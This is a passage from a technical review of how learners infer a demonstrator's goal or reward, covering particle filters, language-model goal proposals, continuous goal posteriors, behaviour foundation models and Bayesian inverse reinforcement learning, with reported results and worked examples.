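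Suppose someone builds a tower that reads "ink", and the filter proposes "pink" as the goal. The person then puts T on top of P. The letters still fit "pink", but someone spelling that word would have no reason to cover the P. The filter therefore lowers the word's weight and usually drops it from the list.

The likelihood comes from a planner, not a learned policy. For each word, the planner estimates how many moves remain after each possible action and gives shorter routes a higher probability. It can therefore score a word without prior training on it, which a learned policy may not be able to do. But it needs a model of how blocks move and has to search for a plan for every candidate. The computation for exact inference is proportional to G × B × T, where G is the number of goals, B is the planning allowance per step and T is the number of steps. The filter reduces G from hundreds to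 a handful.

One hundred people each watched 8 of 16 scenarios. The animation paused at set points so they could add or remove guesses. They earned a bonus if their guesses included the right word, but the bonus shrank as they listed more words. In some scenarios, completing the latest tower was enough to find the word. Others had tempting completions that were irrational given the actions, early moves that pointed to the wrong word, or uncommon answers.

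Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the filter with exact inference over every possible word and with the proposals alone. They measured similarity to people's guesses by the overlap between the two distributions, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They measured accuracy as the average probability given to the true word.

| Method | Similarity to people | Accuracy | Seconds per action |
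|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 15.3% | 7.31 |
| Particle filter, 2 candidates | 0.35 | 17.7% | 0.08 |
| Particle filter, 50 candidates | 0.34 | 17.8% | 0.95 |
| Proposals alone, 2 samples | 0.30 | 14.5% | 0.0004 |
| Proposals alone, 50 samples | 0.32 | 14.6% | 0.003 |

With two candidates, the filter is about 90 times faster than exact inference and at least as accurate on average. It can match exact inference because exact inference is only as good as its prior and its model of planning, and the experimenters wrote the scenarios by hand, so the scenarios may not fit either one. But the probability of the true word varied much more from run to run with two candidates than with fifty (a standard deviation of 22 percentage points compared with 5), so a robot that has to act on a single run should use more than two.

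The similarity results weakly support the filter as a model of people. People's guesses overlapped with other people's by 0.44, and all three methods scored lower. The researchers also chose the filter's settings, including the number of candidates and the way it proposes words, to match the human data. With a cruder proposal rule that completes any tower at random, the two-candidate filter scored 0.29, below exact inference.

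The scenarios with irrational alternatives provide stronger evidence. In these, both people and the filter gave the true word a much higher probability than the proposals alone did, so people evidently use the actions to reject words that the letters suggest.

A short list of candidate goals can leave out the true one, as the scenario spelling "chump" shows. The early moves also fitted "jump" and "hump", and most people didn't think of "chump" until the last step. The two-candidate filter mostly missed it too. Exact inference, which considered every word from the start, gave "chump" a substantial probability two steps earlier. A goal with a low prior can become probable once the evidence favours it, but only if it is on the list.

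### Using the demonstration to shorten the list

If a goal is a state to reach, a successful teacher must pass through it. The learner can therefore consider only the states in the demonstration, so a 100-step demonstration leaves at most 101 candidate goals, however many states exist. The same method narrows the candidates when the goal is an arrangement of blocks. If only three facts about which blocks are close together or stacked are true at the end, at most eight combinations of them could be the full goal.

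This filter takes little computation, but it is reliable only if the teacher succeeded and the recording includes the end of the demonstration. If the teacher dropped the last block, the filter would discard the true goal. The learner also still has to score the goals that remain, such as the two that fit the blue block's final position, to choose between them.

### An unknown number of goals

A different problem arises when a learner has many demonstrations and doesn't know how many goals they involve. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, let the data determine the number. Their method sorts demonstrations into groups with a shared reward function, and each demonstration can either join a group or start a new one:

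P(join group k) ∝ nₖ · P(d|rₖ)

P(start a new group) ∝ α · P(d|r_new)

Here nₖ is the number of other demonstrations in the group, rₖ is the group's reward, and r_new is a new reward drawn from the prior. A larger α makes new groups more likely. If 12 of the other 19 demonstrations are in one group, 7 are in another, and α is 5, the prior probability is 50% for the first group, 29% for the second, and 21% for a new one. These probabilities add up to one even though the number of possible groups is unlimited.

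The method alternates between regrouping the demonstrations and adjusting each group's reward. It evaluates only the few rewards in use and one new proposal at a time. Since the new reward is drawn from the prior, q and P cancel in the importance weight, leaving only the likelihood. Sampling from the prior is simple but can be wasteful, because a random reward rarely explains a particular demonstration well.

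Katupilla and Lakshminath tested this on a 10×10 grid with 20 demonstrations, half from an agent that liked red objects and avoided blue ones, and half from an agent with the opposite preferences. After 500 rounds, the method had grouped all the demonstrations correctly, but it recovered the rewards much less accurately. With vectors rescaled to length one, the inferred rewards were on average 1.36 away from the true ones, almost as far as two unrelated (perpendicular) vectors, which are 1.41 apart. The inferred rewards could still give useful predictions, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, but the result doesn't support the claim of accurate recovery.

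The method did not group agents reliably when there were three kinds. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its groupings scored 0.58 on one grid and 0.48 on another. Katupilla and Lakshminath report that the method found the right number of groups in every run, but also that it couldn't maintain three groups on the second grid. They attribute the errors to agents with different rewards behaving alike, which no prior over the number of goals can fix.

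### Predicting a house one block at a time

A predictor can handle a far larger set of goals if it never has to predict a complete goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) trained an assistant to help a person build a house in the video game Minecraft from a plan that only the person can see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work of this kind.

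The building area has 1,100 locations, and each can hold one of ten block types, counting air. A recurrent network reads the history of the game and predicts a probability for each type at each location. That takes 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The network learns from simulated games in which the goal is known, so this is a form of amortised inference. The network also predicts the person's next action, and the assistant uses both predictions to plan its own moves.

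Separate predictions work well here because the reward is a sum over locations. A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so placing a block that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average. Placing a block therefore raises the expected reward whenever p is above 0.5, even if the assistant can't predict the rest of the house.

However, the predictions would make a poor proposal distribution. If a wall of 20 blocks were equally likely to be all brick or all wood, an assistant that sampled each block separately would get a wall of one material only about once in 500,000 tries. This doesn't affect Laidlaw and colleagues' results, because they don't sample whole houses, but it would matter to a learner that checked complete goals against a policy.

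Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant with a simulated person on houses it had not seen in training. The assistant built 26% of the structure and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only 3%. In an earlier test, some versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also built only 3%. The best version of PPO built 7%, while AssistanceZero built 27%. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO struggled because it had to learn both to predict the goal and to act on it from the same noisy reward.

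Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

These results measure how much the assistant helps, not how accurately it infers the goal. The two can differ because an assistant can help dig a foundation while knowing very little about the planned house. The training goals were all houses, so the assistant might not recognise someone building a bridge. Still, the results are good evidence that a predictor can be useful when there are too many possible goals for any learner to list.

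### Language models as a source of goals

Language models are trained on text about a wide range of human activities, so they are a natural source of candidate goals. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a robot is shown one to three demonstrations, and a vision-language model writes short programs that might describe the goal. One program might describe putting all the utensils in a pot in order of size, whatever utensils are on the table.

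The system rejects any program whose goal the demonstration doesn't achieve. For each remaining program, a planner samples many ways to achieve the goal and estimates how likely someone pursuing it would be to act as the demonstrator did. The language model then uses these scores to write better programs. There are infinitely many programs, so the system can also use a prior that favours short ones.

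The planner's samples help determine how specific the goal is. Suppose the demonstrator carries a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright. Both "put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright" fit. If few of the easy routes to the coaster keep the mug upright, the second goal makes the demonstration much more likely. The partition function Z, described earlier, has the same effect by favouring goals with fewer ways to succeed.

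Zandonati and colleagues acknowledge that their loop doesn't reweight candidates in the principled way a particle filter does. This matters little for picking the best program, since each program gets its own score. The probabilities are less reliable, because the language model might write the same goal in several ways, and each version would get a share of the probability.

In a simulated sorting task with three demonstrations, the full system succeeded in 59% of new scenes, compared with 22% when the language model judged its own proposals. On a real robot arm, the system inferred the right program from a single demonstration for three of four longer tasks, but for none without the planner's scores. Four tasks are too few to estimate accuracy, but the comparison suggests that even proposals from a good source need an independent check.

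Other systems let the language model do the checking too. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes a small set of goals and beliefs, discards the unlikely ones and estimates the probabilities for Bayes' rule. Across five sets of questions about what people want or believe, this method raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, from 63% to 81%. Models have improved greatly since then, so the gain may differ now. Keeping the unlikely hypotheses used 53% more text and hardly changed accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that the model sometimes proposed irrelevant hypotheses and misjudged the likelihoods of similar ones.

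*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a similar system that starts with 20 hypotheses about a person's preferences. At each step, the system generates six actions the person might take and estimates how likely each one is under every hypothesis. In one example, the system gave the person's true preferences the highest probability, but a baseline model did not.

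Using a language model this way makes proper importance weights hard to calculate. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a method modelled on the particle filter but leaves out the full weights, because most commercial services don't provide the probabilities their models assign to the text they generate. Without these probabilities, q is unknown. Scoring each distinct hypothesis once avoids the problem if the system can tell when two differently worded hypotheses mean the same thing.

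Language models can also judge goals poorly when they are given a list of them. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) includes examples from a block-stacking problem. In one, the model was given a single action and assigned every goal the same likelihood. In another, it narrowed 21 goals down to 8 and dropped the true one. Equal likelihoods may be reasonable after an uninformative action, but dropping the true goal is more serious because the model can't recover it from later actions unless it proposes it again.

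*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how much it helps a robot to have a list of the possible goals. The robot helps a simulated person cook one of 30 recipes. The person first states a preference, such as something sweet, and a language model then proposes dishes and revises them as the person acts. The robot took an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps per meal when it had to come up with the dishes itself, and 1.9 when it had the list of 30 recipes.

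The robot can also ask a question when its uncertainty is high enough to justify interrupting. With the same small language model, asking questions reduced the unnecessary steps to 4.1 without the list and 1.6 with it, so the list helped more than the questions did. Adding stored ways to cook each recipe and a goal predictor trained on 300,000 action sequences cut them to 0.1, even without questions. Some of that improvement must come from knowing the steps of each recipe, not from better goal inference.

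All 30 recipes were ordinary pastas, stews, salads, oatmeals, smoothies and parfaits, which a language model would readily generate. A cook improvising an unusual dish would be a harder test of whether the robot can infer a goal that no one has listed.

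## Continuous goal spaces

If the goal is a point, such as the spot on a table where a robot should leave a cup, the candidates form a continuum and no single one has a probability above zero. The posterior becomes a density p(g|d), which gives probabilities only to regions. Bayes' rule keeps its form, but an integral replaces the sum in the denominator:

p(g|d) = p(g) · ∏ π(aᵢ|sᵢ,g) / ∫ p(g′) · ∏ π(aᵢ|sᵢ,g′) dg′

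"Correct" also needs a new definition. The learner will never predict the exact point, so the experimenter has to choose a tolerance, say one centimetre, and count any answer within it as correct. Accuracy figures from two experiments are comparable only if both use the same tolerance.

The best single answer depends on what the learner needs. If its guess must fall within a very small distance of the goal, it should pick the peak of the density. To minimise the average squared error, it should pick the mean. If the density has two separate peaks, the mean can lie between them, where the goal almost certainly isn't.

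### A case with an exact answer

Suppose a gripper slides along a rail towards a goal g. At position s it moves by:

a = k(g − s) + noise

With k = 0.5, it covers half the remaining distance on average. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing by k and adding s gives:

s + a/k = g + noise/k

The learner can see everything on the left. Each step therefore acts as a reading of the goal, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5/0.5 = 1. Here are four steps:

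| Step | Position | Movement | Reading of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.75 | 7 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 0.375 | 7 |

Let the prior be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Multiplying normal densities gives another normal density, up to a constant, and their precisions (one over the variance) add. The four readings each have a precision of 1 and the prior has a precision of 1/100, for a total of 4.01. The posterior mean is (6 + 8 + 7 + 7)/4.01 = 6.98, and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√4.01 = 0.50.

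The gripper has only reached 6.625, so the learner has inferred a goal beyond any position the teacher has visited. The learner assigns a 68% probability to the goal being within 0.5 of its estimate and 95% to it being within 1. Halving the standard deviation would take about four times as many steps.

All this depends on the learner having the right k. A teacher with k = 0.25 moves only a quarter of the way at each step, so every reading falls halfway between the gripper and the goal. If the goal is 7 and the noise is zero, the readings are 3.5, 4.4, 5.0 and 5.5. The learner estimates the goal at 4.6, again with a standard deviation of 0.50, which puts the true goal almost five standard deviations away. The formula for the standard deviation doesn't use the readings, so it can't reveal the error. A learner that also checked the readings for a trend would notice that they keep rising.

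### Why a neural policy has no such formula

For continuous actions, a neural policy typically outputs a mean μ(s,g) and a standard deviation σ(s,g). In the rail example, the mean was a straight-line function of g and the standard deviation was constant, so the log likelihood was a parabola in g and the posterior stayed normal. A network's mean and standard deviation can both vary nonlinearly with g, so the posterior may not be normal.

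For instance, if a robot has to leave a room by its only door, it starts the same way for every goal outside, and the likelihood is flat across all of them. If two goals on either side of an obstacle require the same first move, the likelihood has two peaks. In these cases the integral has no closed form, so the learner has to approximate or avoid it.

### Grids, gradients and samples

The simplest approximation is to lay a grid over the goal space and score each point as if it were one of a finite list of goals. With 100 points along each axis, this takes 100 policy evaluations per step for a goal on a line, 10,000 for a goal on a table, and a million for a goal in a room. A goal that specifies the positions of three blocks has nine coordinates, so its grid has 10¹⁸ points.

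The grid spacing also has to be smaller than the width of the posterior, which narrows as the demonstration gets longer. After 100 steps on the rail, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.1. If its peak is at 7.4 and the grid points are one unit apart, the learner gives the point at 7 a probability above 99.9%, although the posterior has almost no probability near 7. Grids suit goals with one or two dimensions, and perhaps three.

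Gradient ascent avoids the grid. A neural policy is differentiable in its goal input, so the learner can start from a guess and repeatedly move it in the direction that raises the score:

g ← g + η · ∇[log p(g) + Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ,g)]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to g and η sets the step size. On the rail the gradient is 28 − 4.01g. Starting from 0 with η = 0.1, the guess moves to 2.8, then 4.5, then 5.5. Each step covers about 40% of the remaining distance. Self Other-Modeling searches its network's goal input in much the same way.

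The number of dimensions matters much less for gradient ascent, but the search finds only one peak, which may be the wrong one. Starting from several points and keeping the best result helps. The search can also pass through meaningless goals. The block environment describes a goal by yes-or-no facts, and gradient ascent could arrive at 0.4 for "blue on top of green". A point midway between two reachable positions might be inside a wall. The policy was never trained on such goals but still outputs action probabilities for them, and those probabilities may fit the demonstration well. A learner can guard against this by moving its answer to the nearest goal it has reached and scoring that goal instead.

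The location of a peak also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The usual remedy is to measure how sharply the score curves at the peak and treat the posterior as a normal density with the same curvature. On the rail, this gives exactly 0.50. With a neural policy, it describes only one peak, even if there are others.

Sampling can recover the whole posterior. A learner could draw goals from the prior and weight them, but most draws would be wasted. On the rail, about 6% land within 1 of the posterior mean. With three such coordinates, only about one in 4,000 would be that close in all three.

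Markov chain Monte Carlo wastes fewer samples. It takes a random walk through the goal space, at each step proposing a goal near the current one and comparing their posterior densities. It moves if the new density is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the current one. The normalizing integral is the same for both goals, so it cancels in this ratio. On the rail, the walk would accept a proposed move from 7 to 8 about 13% of the time. In the long run, it spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. This can take a very long time if the posterior has peaks with a wide gap between them, because the walk seldom crosses the gap.

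### Networks that output a density

A goal predictor can do this work in advance. In place of one score per goal, it outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal density, and training minimises:

−log q(g|d) = ½((g − μ)/σ)² + log σ + constant

This is the normal log density used earlier to score continuous actions, with the sign reversed.

A single normal density has only one peak. If the goal is equally likely to be at −5 or 5, the network's best prediction has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and a learner that heads for 0 will miss the goal. A network can instead output several normal densities with a weight for each, but this requires training more parameters.

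### Contrastive IRL

Contrastive IRL (Wantlin and colleagues, ICML 2026) trains its goal predictor on the learner's own attempts and uses a normal density of this kind. A goal is a state, or a few of a state's coordinates, such as the position of a robot's body. The reward for goal g is proportional to the chance of arriving at g on the next step, so an agent's total discounted reward measures how much of its future it will spend at g.

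The learner's policy relies on a critic, a network that judges actions. It sees a state, an action and a set of candidate future states, and has to pick out the one that came later in the same run. With enough training, its score approaches:

f(s,a,g) = log [ p(g comes later | s,a) / p(g) ]

Here p(g) is how common g is in the data overall. The policy learns to choose actions that score highly for its goal, with a small entropy bonus. The critic learns even from attempts that miss their goal, because every later state in a run counts as one the run reached. The learner fits a smooth density to the states it has visited and practises on the least typical ones.

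The goal predictor is a small network with two hidden layers. It outputs a mean μₜ and a variance σₜ² for each state-action pair, and multiplying the resulting densities gives:

mean = Σ(μₜ/σₜ²) / Σ(1/σₜ²)

variance = 1 / Σ(1/σₜ²)

The calculation is the same as for the rail, except that the network's output determines how informative each step is. A step along a corridor that leads to many goals can have a large variance and therefore little weight.

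Wantlin and colleagues show that a step-by-step model can represent the true posterior, but their training objective, as written, fits each step's density separately. Each density therefore already includes the prior, so multiplying them counts the prior once per step. This hardly matters with the wide prior on the rail, where the estimate would be 6.93 instead of 6.98. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the correct estimate would be 5.6, but the product would give 3.5. The state an agent has reached is also evidence about its goal, and the product counts that evidence again at later steps. The stated variance will therefore tend to be too small, though this does no harm when the learner only uses the peak.

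The tests used an expert trained with the same contrastive method, but on the actual test goals. In each environment, it gave one demonstration for each of 2,000 goals. The imitation score is the learner's total reward divided by the expert's. The main environments were a two-jointed arm reaching for a point, an arm pushing an object to a spot, and a four-legged robot walking to a position. Contrastive IRL scored highest in all three, ahead of a policy that copies the action from the most similar state in the demonstration and two pretrained models that infer a reward function instead of a goal, HILP and the forward-backward model. The forward-backward model still scored lower than contrastive IRL after training on the expert's data.

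Much of this lead comes from better policies rather than better inference. When Wantlin and colleagues gave both methods the last state of the demonstration as the goal, the forward-backward model still scored only a small fraction of what contrastive IRL did. Giving it the goal that contrastive IRL had inferred raised its score but didn't close the gap. The experts could reach their goals and stay there, so the last state of a demonstration nearly reveals the goal. An unfinished demonstration is a better test of inference. In an unfinished demonstration with the four-legged robot, the predicted density narrowed towards the true goal as the learner saw more of the walk.

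Practising on self-chosen goals worked nearly as well as practising on the real test goals for the reaching arm, but fell further short for the pushing arm and the four-legged robot. As mazes grew larger, however, learners that chose their own goals kept up their performance, while those practising on the test goals failed, perhaps because they had no easier goals to learn from first.

Wantlin and colleagues also tested demonstrations of tasks other than reaching a place. Experts trained with ordinary rewards made the four-legged robot run forward, jump or flip. When a goal could include the body's velocity as well as its position, contrastive IRL fell short of the experts, but by less than the other pretrained models did. Training with this larger goal space took 600 million steps, compared with 30 million for goals that were only positions.

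The learner needs a simulator to practise in, and a single state can't summarise a task with several stages. Each policy was trained from only one random seed, so it's unclear how much the scores would vary between seeds. The main results measure reward, not the distance between the inferred goal and the true one. In the experiments with goal-reaching experts, the expert had learned by the same method as the learner, so these experiments provide little evidence about teachers who act differently.

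### Behaviour foundation models

Behaviour foundation models, the pretrained families of policies that Agrawal and colleagues made more robust, handle a much wider class of tasks than reaching a state. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, worked with the forward-backward model. It is based on the successor measure, which is the discounted time a policy will spend in each part of the state space after taking action a in state s. Multiplying that time by the reward in each state gives the value of the action, whatever the reward function is. The model approximates the successor measure M with two learned vectors:

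M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

A vector z represents the task and has 50 or 100 numbers in these experiments. B(s′) describes a state s′, F(s,a,z) describes where the policy for z will go, and ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data. For a known reward r, z is the average of r(s)·B(s) over the training data, and the policy for z picks the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z. If the task is to reach a single state g, z is B(g), up to a scale factor. Pretraining uses recordings of an agent exploring without any reward.

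A learner has to find z from a demonstration without being told the reward. Pirotta and colleagues compared several ways to do this on 21 tasks in a maze and with three simulated bodies. Each learner saw one demonstration, and the imitation score is again the share of the expert's reward that the learner earned.

| Method | How it chooses z | Time | Imitation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action likelihood | Makes the teacher's actions as probable as possible | 1 minute | 68.2% |
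| Visit averaging | Averages B over the states the teacher visited | Under 5 seconds | 68.8% |
| Feature matching | Matches the average B of the states that will follow | 3 minutes | 50.9% |
| Bellman gap | Makes predicted visits consistent along the teacher's path | 4 minutes | 59.1% |
| Moving goal | Keeps resetting z to B of the state ten steps ahead | Under 5 seconds | 76.6% |

The best conventional method scored 70.0%, but it had to train a new policy for every task, which took seven hours. Behavioural cloning from scratch scored 30.9%.

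The action-likelihood method is own-policy inference with a vector z in place of the goal. It sums log π(a|s,z) over the demonstration and adjusts z by gradient ascent to increase that sum. The method scored 68.2% when the search started from the visit-averaging answer, but 19.1% when it started from a random point. The Bellman-gap method was much less sensitive to the starting point, falling only from 59.1% to 52.7%.

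Visit averaging ignores the teacher's actions and the order of the states, so it can infer where the teacher was going but not the route. In one maze task, the agent had to reach a room by the long way round and lost points for going the short way. The expert earned 666 points, the moving goal 544, action likelihood 156 and visit averaging −77, probably because visit averaging went the short way. Ignoring the route can also help. When the demonstrations showed only an established behaviour, such as a body already walking, and the learner had to start from an arbitrary posture, reward-based methods like visit averaging were almost unaffected. Methods that match the teacher's actions or features lost the most performance.

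The moving goal scores best, but it never infers the goal of the whole demonstration. It follows the recording from one moment to the next, so it can't combine several demonstrations or continue past the end of one. It can copy behaviour that no single goal explains, such as a sequence of yoga poses, where it earned about half of the available reward.

Extra demonstrations hardly improved the pretrained methods. Behavioural cloning from scratch with 100 demonstrations did only marginally better than the pretrained methods with one. Pirotta and colleagues think errors in the pretrained model limit their performance, and these errors would remain even with unlimited demonstrations.

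The likelihood method also needs policies that give every action some probability. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard forward-backward training may produce only deterministic policies, under which any action the policy would not choose has a likelihood of zero. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising the squared difference between the policy's action and the teacher's. Bagatella and colleagues instead add an entropy bonus, so that the length of z controls how random the policy is, from uniform at length zero to nearly deterministic as the length approaches one. They developed this for tasks that no ordinary reward can express, but a learner could also use it to infer how erratic a teacher is along with the task.

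### When visit averaging picks the wrong reward

The two-state proof of Wantlin and colleagues, described earlier, concerns visit averaging. The demonstrator keeps trying to leave the first state, but the rule infers that this state is its goal. The share of discounted time that the demonstrator spends there is:

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ/2)

With a discount factor γ of 0.5, this is two-thirds.

The proof covers only this rule, not action likelihood. It requires a discount factor below 2/3, which is equivalent to demonstrations that last fewer than three steps on average. Pirotta and colleagues used discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99 and demonstrations of about a thousand steps, and visit averaging did as well as action likelihood in those conditions.

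Their earlier paper also contains a partial answer to the proof. They derive visit averaging from a reward that divides the teacher's visits to a state by the visits to it in the training data. The proof leaves out this division, which amounts to assuming that the training data cover both states equally. With the division, the learner prefers whichever state the teacher visits more than the training data do.

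Suppose the training data come from an agent that chooses between the two actions at random. With a discount factor of 0.5, it spends 80% of its time in the first state and 20% in the second, while the demonstrator spends 67% and 33%. The inferred rewards are 0.67/0.80 = 0.83 for the first state and 0.33/0.20 = 1.67 for the second, so the learner correctly tries to leave.

The rule can still fail, because its answer now depends on how the training data were collected. It fails again when the data cover the states evenly, which is often the aim of exploration. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, it fails if the first state makes up less than about 2% of the data. The partition function, described earlier, corrects for difficulty without depending on how the data were collected.

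*Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) shows a different weakness in how these models infer a task. The agent knew the reward and searched for a better z by practising. Its performance rose by 10 to 40% within a few tens of episodes, so the models already contained better policies than their inference step had found.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, identify one cause. The usual method fits the reward by least squares over all states, so a few states with high rewards have little influence. This is a serious problem for goals, where the reward is concentrated in one place. They added a term that keeps the fitted reward of high-reward states above that of low-reward ones. In one maze task, this raised the success rate from 48% to 67%. Both studies start from a known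 reward, so the gains from better inference could differ when the learner has only a demonstration.

### Posteriors over reward functions

These methods return one task vector, with no measure of uncertainty. A Bayesian learner infers a distribution over reward functions, which can have a separate value for every state. Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method sampled reward functions with Markov chain Monte Carlo. As Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that method must repeatedly solve a reinforcement learning problem, because the likelihood of the teacher's actions depends on the best behaviour under each proposed reward. Its random walk also works poorly in many dimensions.

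Bajgar and colleagues' method, QVIRL, works in the other direction. It starts with Q\*(s,a), the best total reward obtainable after taking action a in state s, and gets the reward by subtraction:

r(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − γ · E[max Q\*(s′,a′)]

The maximum is over the next action a′, and E averages over the next state. If an action has a Q-value of 10, the best next action has a Q-value of 8 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. Computing rewards from Q-values takes one step, while computing Q-values from rewards would require planning.

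QVIRL's network outputs a joint normal distribution over the Q-values, including how they vary together. Modeling how they vary together matters because the likelihood, which has the same form as Ramachandran and Amir's, doesn't change if the Q-values of all actions in a state rise by the same amount. The demonstrations can therefore determine the differences between these Q-values much more precisely than their overall level. Training makes the demonstrations probable while keeping the implied distribution of rewards close to the prior. The maximum of several normal variables isn't normal, so QVIRL replaces it with a normal variable of about the same mean and variance.

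Bajgar and colleagues tested the posterior on 100 random 8×8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. They compared it with ValueWalk, a slow but accurate sampler, and with AVRIL, an earlier fast method that keeps only one estimate of the Q-values. In the table, a return of 0 matches a random policy and 100 is optimal.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Return of the learner's policy |
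|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

QVIRL's intervals contain the true reward almost exactly as often as they should, while AVRIL's are far too narrow. The test conditions were favourable because the simulated teacher chose its actions by the rule the methods assume. A human teacher may not follow that rule, and the intervals could then be wrong in the same way as the rail learner's estimate of 4.6.

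One way for a learner to use its uncertainty about the reward is to choose a policy that does well under the worst 10% of plausible rewards instead of on average. For QVIRL, this raised the worst-case return only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered the average return over plausible rewards from 106 to 90. QVIRL did worse than ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues attribute partly to QVIRL's less accurate estimate of the extremes of the posterior.

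QVIRL also scales to much larger problems than the samplers can handle. It learned two Atari games from raw pixels with 20 demonstrations each, a first for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that returns a single estimate. It also gave much higher probability to expert actions that it hadn't seen in training. However, its likelihood sums over all possible actions, and these tasks have only a few. A robot arm with continuous actions would need a further approximation.

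The clearest benefit came from letting the learner choose where demonstrations start. In the grids, it could choose up to 30 starting positions and request a short demonstration from each. The learner improved almost as fast when it chose using QVIRL's uncertainty as when it used ValueWalk's, while the learner using AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. In a simulated lunar landing, where ValueWalk is too slow to run, a learner that chose its starting points using QVIRL's uncertainty did substantially better than one given random starting points.
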